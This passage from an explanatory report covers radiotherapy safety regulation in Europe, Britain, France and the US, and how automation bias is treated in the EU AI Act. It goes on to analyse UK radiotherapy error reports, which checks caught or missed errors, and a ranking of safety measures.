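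Britain did this with the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017, which still apply after Brexit and are equally general about how to verify a treatment. According to the UK government's 2025 guidance, employers must analyse actual and potential accidental exposures with a medical physics expert's help, and notify an inspectorate of significant ones.

English hospitals had a stricter rule in 2008, set by the health service's peer-review measures rather than the regulations. A medical physics expert had to be responsible for the second calculation, which had to use data independent of the planning computer. The Royal College of Radiologists also recommended in vivo dosimetry at the start of treatment for most patients. Only 30% to 40% of British centres routinely took these measurements at the time, and the others cited cost and practicality. Denmark and Sweden already required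 them by law, and France was about to.

After the Épinal overdoses, France made these checks a condition of permission to treat patients. From 2008, its National Cancer Institute's approval criteria required a second calculation of the monitor units, and in vivo dosimetry where technically possible. The exception for technical limits is awkward, because Épinal had stopped using its skin detectors for much the same reason.

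In the United States, the rules depend on the source of the radiation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or a state under an agreement with it, regulates radioactive sources such as cobalt. The commission's rule 10 CFR 35.41 requires written procedures for checking manual and computer-generated dose calculations, and for verifying that the computer-generated ones are transferred correctly to the treatment console. Linear accelerators, which treat most patients, contain no radioactive source, so the states regulate their use, and the rules vary by state. The FDA regulates planning software as a product but doesn't tell hospitals how to check a plan. American physicists' guidelines on plan review and second calculations are professional advice unless a state or an accrediting body adopts them.

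The IAEA's basic safety standards (GSR Part 3, 2014) require an independent check of a machine's calibration before it is used to treat patients. Such a check could have caught the misread timer in Costa Rica. The standards bind the agency's own operations and projects it assists, but they don't bind a country's hospitals generally unless the country adopts them.

| Rules | Legal force | Second calculation | In vivo dosimetry |
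|---|---|---|---|
| Euratom directive | Binds EU governments | Not named | Not named |
| UK regulations | Law | Not named | Not named |
| French approval criteria, 2008 | Condition of permission to treat | Compulsory | Compulsory where technically possible |
| US federal rules for radioactive sources | Law | Procedures for checking calculations compulsory | Not named |
| US state rules for linear accelerators | Law | Varies | Varies |
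| IAEA basic safety standards | Binding once a country adopts them | Compulsory for calibration only | Not named |

### Automation bias in the law

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 explicitly mentions automation bias. Article 14 requires the manufacturer of a high-risk AI system to design it so that the people overseeing it can remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on its output, understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

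Under the EU AI Act, an AI contouring program counts as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside body's approval. A conventional planning program that calculates dose from fixed equations probably isn't AI under the Act. Article 14 would therefore apply to such a contouring program, but probably not to a planning program like the one in Panama.

Under the Act as passed, these duties apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to August 2028, and a month later it proposed exempting medical devices from most of the Act's direct requirements. Contouring software does not have to comply yet under either timetable.

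Article 14 may achieve little through awareness alone. Training about automation bias helped Skitka's students resist wrong instructions but not notice what the computer had missed. The power to override the software also helps little when a doctor sees nothing wrong with the outline.

The FDA discussed automation bias, particularly in hurried decisions, in its 2022 guidance on clinical decision support software, which it replaced in January 2026. Neither version matters much for contouring, because the guidance explains which programs are not regulated as medical devices, and programs that analyse medical images are regulated.

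In 2008 Britain's Royal College of Radiologists listed over-reliance on automated procedures among the causes of radiotherapy errors. In a warning that has no legal force, it said that staff find it hard to recognise a fault in a system that has always seemed reliable, and that they lose their own skills if they stop using them.

### What British departments report

British providers report errors and near misses to a voluntary national system. They filed 5,424 reports for April to July 2026, according to the UK Health Security Agency's *Triannual RTE (radiotherapy event) analysis and learning report issue 50*. Of these, 138 were serious enough that the law required the hospital to notify an inspectorate.

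Only 24 of the 138 affected the treatment itself. Ninety-eight involved extra images to check the patient's position, and 11 involved extra planning scans. In a typical imaging case, the equipment fails partway through and staff have to repeat the image, which gives the patient a small additional dose.

The agency estimated 0.9 reportable incidents per 1,000 prescriptions for 2022–2023. Its *Biennial radiotherapy event data analysis and learning report number 9* (2026) puts the figure for 2024–2025 at 1.3, based on 584 incidents and about 435,000 prescriptions. Only 158 of those incidents, about one in every 2,750 prescriptions, affected treatment, commonly for a single session.

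Large overdoses are much rarer. The Royal College of Radiologists analysed the incidents that British hospitals reported under a legal requirement from May 2000 to August 2006, when they were giving about 130,000 courses of radiotherapy a year. In 29 incidents, the patient's dose exceeded the intended dose by more than 10 Gy. Staff noticed five of these early enough to compensate in the remaining sessions. The other 24 were likely to cause harm, a rate of about 3 per 100,000 courses.

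Five of the 29 were calculation errors, such as using the wrong data or entering the wrong daily dose in the planning computer. This is about one in 160,000 courses over the whole period. Another seven involved the wrong side or site, or a wrong prescription. The true rate of calculation errors is probably higher, because hospitals did not have to report underdoses and could not report errors they never noticed.

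### Which checks failed and which worked

For each reported error, staff can record which checks missed it and which one found it. The table compares the 2024–2025 counts from the biennial report. The last column is a rough calculation from the other two.

| Check | Times it missed an error | Times it found one | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving images of the patient's position | 1,122 | 3,149 | 74% |
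| Reviewing notes and data during the course | 289 | 1,066 | 79% |
| Final checks at the treatment machine | 1,022 | 847 | 45% |
| Final check of planning | 925 | 507 | 35% |
| Final check of data entry | 1,015 | 488 | 32% |

Image approval has both the most recorded failures and the most recorded successes, probably because it is done so often. The checks at the end of each stage look much weaker. Together with the checks on pre-treatment imaging, they account for 41% of all recorded failures.

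The 35% for the planning check is close to the 38% that Gopan and colleagues found for physicists reviewing plans with detectable errors. This may be coincidence, and both figures exclude errors that staff never noticed or fixed without reporting.

The ranking also depends on what counts as a check. The UK Health Security Agency's *Triannual RTE analysis and learning report issue 49*, which covers December 2025 to March 2026, uses an older list of checks. The most common failure in that report, at 18%, was in managing unexpected events, such as a machine breakdown. The agency has since removed that item from its list because it now counts only steps added to the core work of planning and treatment as checks.

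In vivo dosimetry found six of the 500 incidents notified to the inspectorates for which the method of detection is known. Image approval found 185, and follow-up consultations after treatment found eight. But most reportable incidents concern imaging, which a measurement of the treatment dose cannot detect. If about 27% of the 500 incidents affected treatment, as in the voluntary reports, in vivo dosimetry found six of roughly 135. That is still a small share, but many of those errors may have put the right dose in the wrong place, and some departments may not have been measuring the dose at all.

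The agency says that many of the checks that fail depend on people spotting a mistake late in the process. It mentions these checks' "vulnerability to cognitive bias" and doubts about their independence, and wants more controls that prevent errors earlier. But its reports can't be used to tell how often automation bias was involved. The ten most commonly recorded causes include slips, poor communication and failure to recognise a hazard, but none is specifically about trusting a computer too much. If a physicist approved a wrong dose because the software produced it, a colleague could reasonably record that under any of several causes.

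### Why more reports may not mean more errors

The number of reports rose by 27% between the first and second four-month periods of 2026. The UK Health Security Agency thinks a national workshop that encouraged departments to report may partly explain the increase. If a workshop can raise the number of reports, a rising total is poor evidence that treatment is becoming more dangerous.

Reporting habits vary widely. According to the biennial report, the number of reports per provider ranged from 12 to 2,242 over 2024–2025. Those figures aren't adjusted for hospital size, but size alone is unlikely to explain such a gap. In a 2024 survey, every provider said it reported the most serious incidents, but fewer than half said they reported incidents at every level.

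Hospitals don't always classify their incidents correctly either. In the UK Health Security Agency's *Triannual RTE analysis and learning report issue 46* (2025), hospitals had labelled 12 of the 138 reportable incidents as minor or as not affecting treatment, and the agency's staff corrected them. (The total for April to July 2026 is also 138, by coincidence.) The same report gives an average delay of 35 days between an event and its arrival in the national system. One delay was 2,415 days, though that might be a typing mistake in the date.

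With issue 46, the agency also began counting each affected patient separately. One event involving data files for a planning system affected 12 patients, so it accounted for 12 of that period's 138 reportable incidents. From April to July 2026, 72 events that each affected between 2 and 16 patients produced 208 reports. Part of the apparent rise since 2022–2023 may therefore come from counting patients instead of events. The official guidance on which repeated images a hospital must report also changed in August 2024, and the agency thinks this explains a later fall in reportable incidents.

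A single fault can greatly change the error figures. The 181 incidents that hospitals reported from 2000 to 2006 affected 338 patients, but one incident accounted for 132 of them. Excluding it would lower the rate of affected patients from about 41 to 25 per 100,000 courses. This incident appears to be the British dynamic-wedge error, which caused underdoses. If so, the hospital had no legal duty to report it.

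Errors that last for years distort incident statistics the most. A reporting system like today's would have received no reports of the North Staffordshire underdoses for about nine years, then more than a thousand at once. A department therefore cannot conclude from a low incident rate that its planning data are right.

Reportable incidents that affected treatment fell from 0.8% of all reports in the second quarter of 2024 to 0.3% in the last quarter of 2025. The agency suggests that this may reflect safer treatment, and it may be right, but the share can also fall because departments report more imaging faults. By April to July 2026, the share had risen to 0.44%. There were only 24 such incidents in those four months, so neither the fall nor the rise is strong evidence of a change in safety.

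Reporting systems elsewhere don't give a better estimate of the error rate. The American RO-ILS and the IAEA's SAFRON are voluntary, and are more useful for learning how errors happen than for counting them. The UK government warns against comparing countries directly because their services and professional roles differ.

Legally required error reports are hard to compare across countries because the thresholds differ. In the early 2000s, British hospitals had to report any treatment course that delivered a dose at least 10% too high. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission generally requires a report when the total dose is at least 20% too high or too low, and its rule covers only radioactive sources.

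### Have traditional safety measures reached their limit?

The UK government says the frequency and type of reported errors have been "stubbornly consistent" for several years and suggests that the influence of traditional safety approaches may have plateaued. It describes these approaches as learning mainly from incidents, often by focusing on the last person involved.

The idea is plausible, but a steady number of reports is weak evidence for it, because treatment could have become safer while staff became more willing to report. Since then, reports have risen by 17% between consecutive two-year periods, while attendances rose by only 5%. The agency takes this as a sign of better reporting, though it also mentions staff shortages and heavier workloads as possible causes. If better reporting can raise the total this way, it could also have hidden an earlier improvement in safety.

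Some evidence suggests that learning from incidents still works. In 2019, hospitals reported a rise in serious errors in verifying the patient's diagnosis or the extent of the disease. The national system published advice in June 2020, and both the number of these errors and their share of serious incidents fell over the following years. The government does not claim that the advice caused the fall.

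Its 2025 guidance proposes that investigators examine the whole system, including equipment, tasks, staffing and management. It also recommends that departments treat patients as partners in safety and study ordinary work that goes well, because staff often depart from the written procedure to get the job done. In Panama, an auditor who had watched someone enter the blocks for a real patient might have found the new method before anyone was hurt.

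Older, simpler treatments still account for a notable share of reportable incidents, although departments use them less. The guidance suggests that staff may be losing familiarity with them, and it recommends regular practice and competence checks for rare techniques. The two Edinburgh radiographers rarely did the calculation in which they both forgot the same step.

The guidance also ranks safety measures by how effective they tend to be:

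1. Forcing functions, such as interlocks that block an unsafe action
2. Automation, such as electronic transfer of data
3. Simpler and more standard procedures
4. Reminders, checklists and independent checks
5. Rules and policies
6. Education and training

The top and bottom of this list fit the evidence well, but the fourth group combines measures of very different strength. Constant reminders to verify didn't help Skitka's students, whereas independent recalculation caught most of the failing phantoms in the American audits. A department that treated the two as equivalent might drop recalculation, one of its best defences against a wrong dose.

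Automation, ranked second, can also lead staff to omit checks. Electronic transfer prevents copying mistakes, but in Auckland it was the reason staff left monitor units off their final checklist. The guidance recommends that departments train staff, test new technology and monitor its performance. When a department automates a step, it should also review its existing checks for any that relied on a person doing that step.
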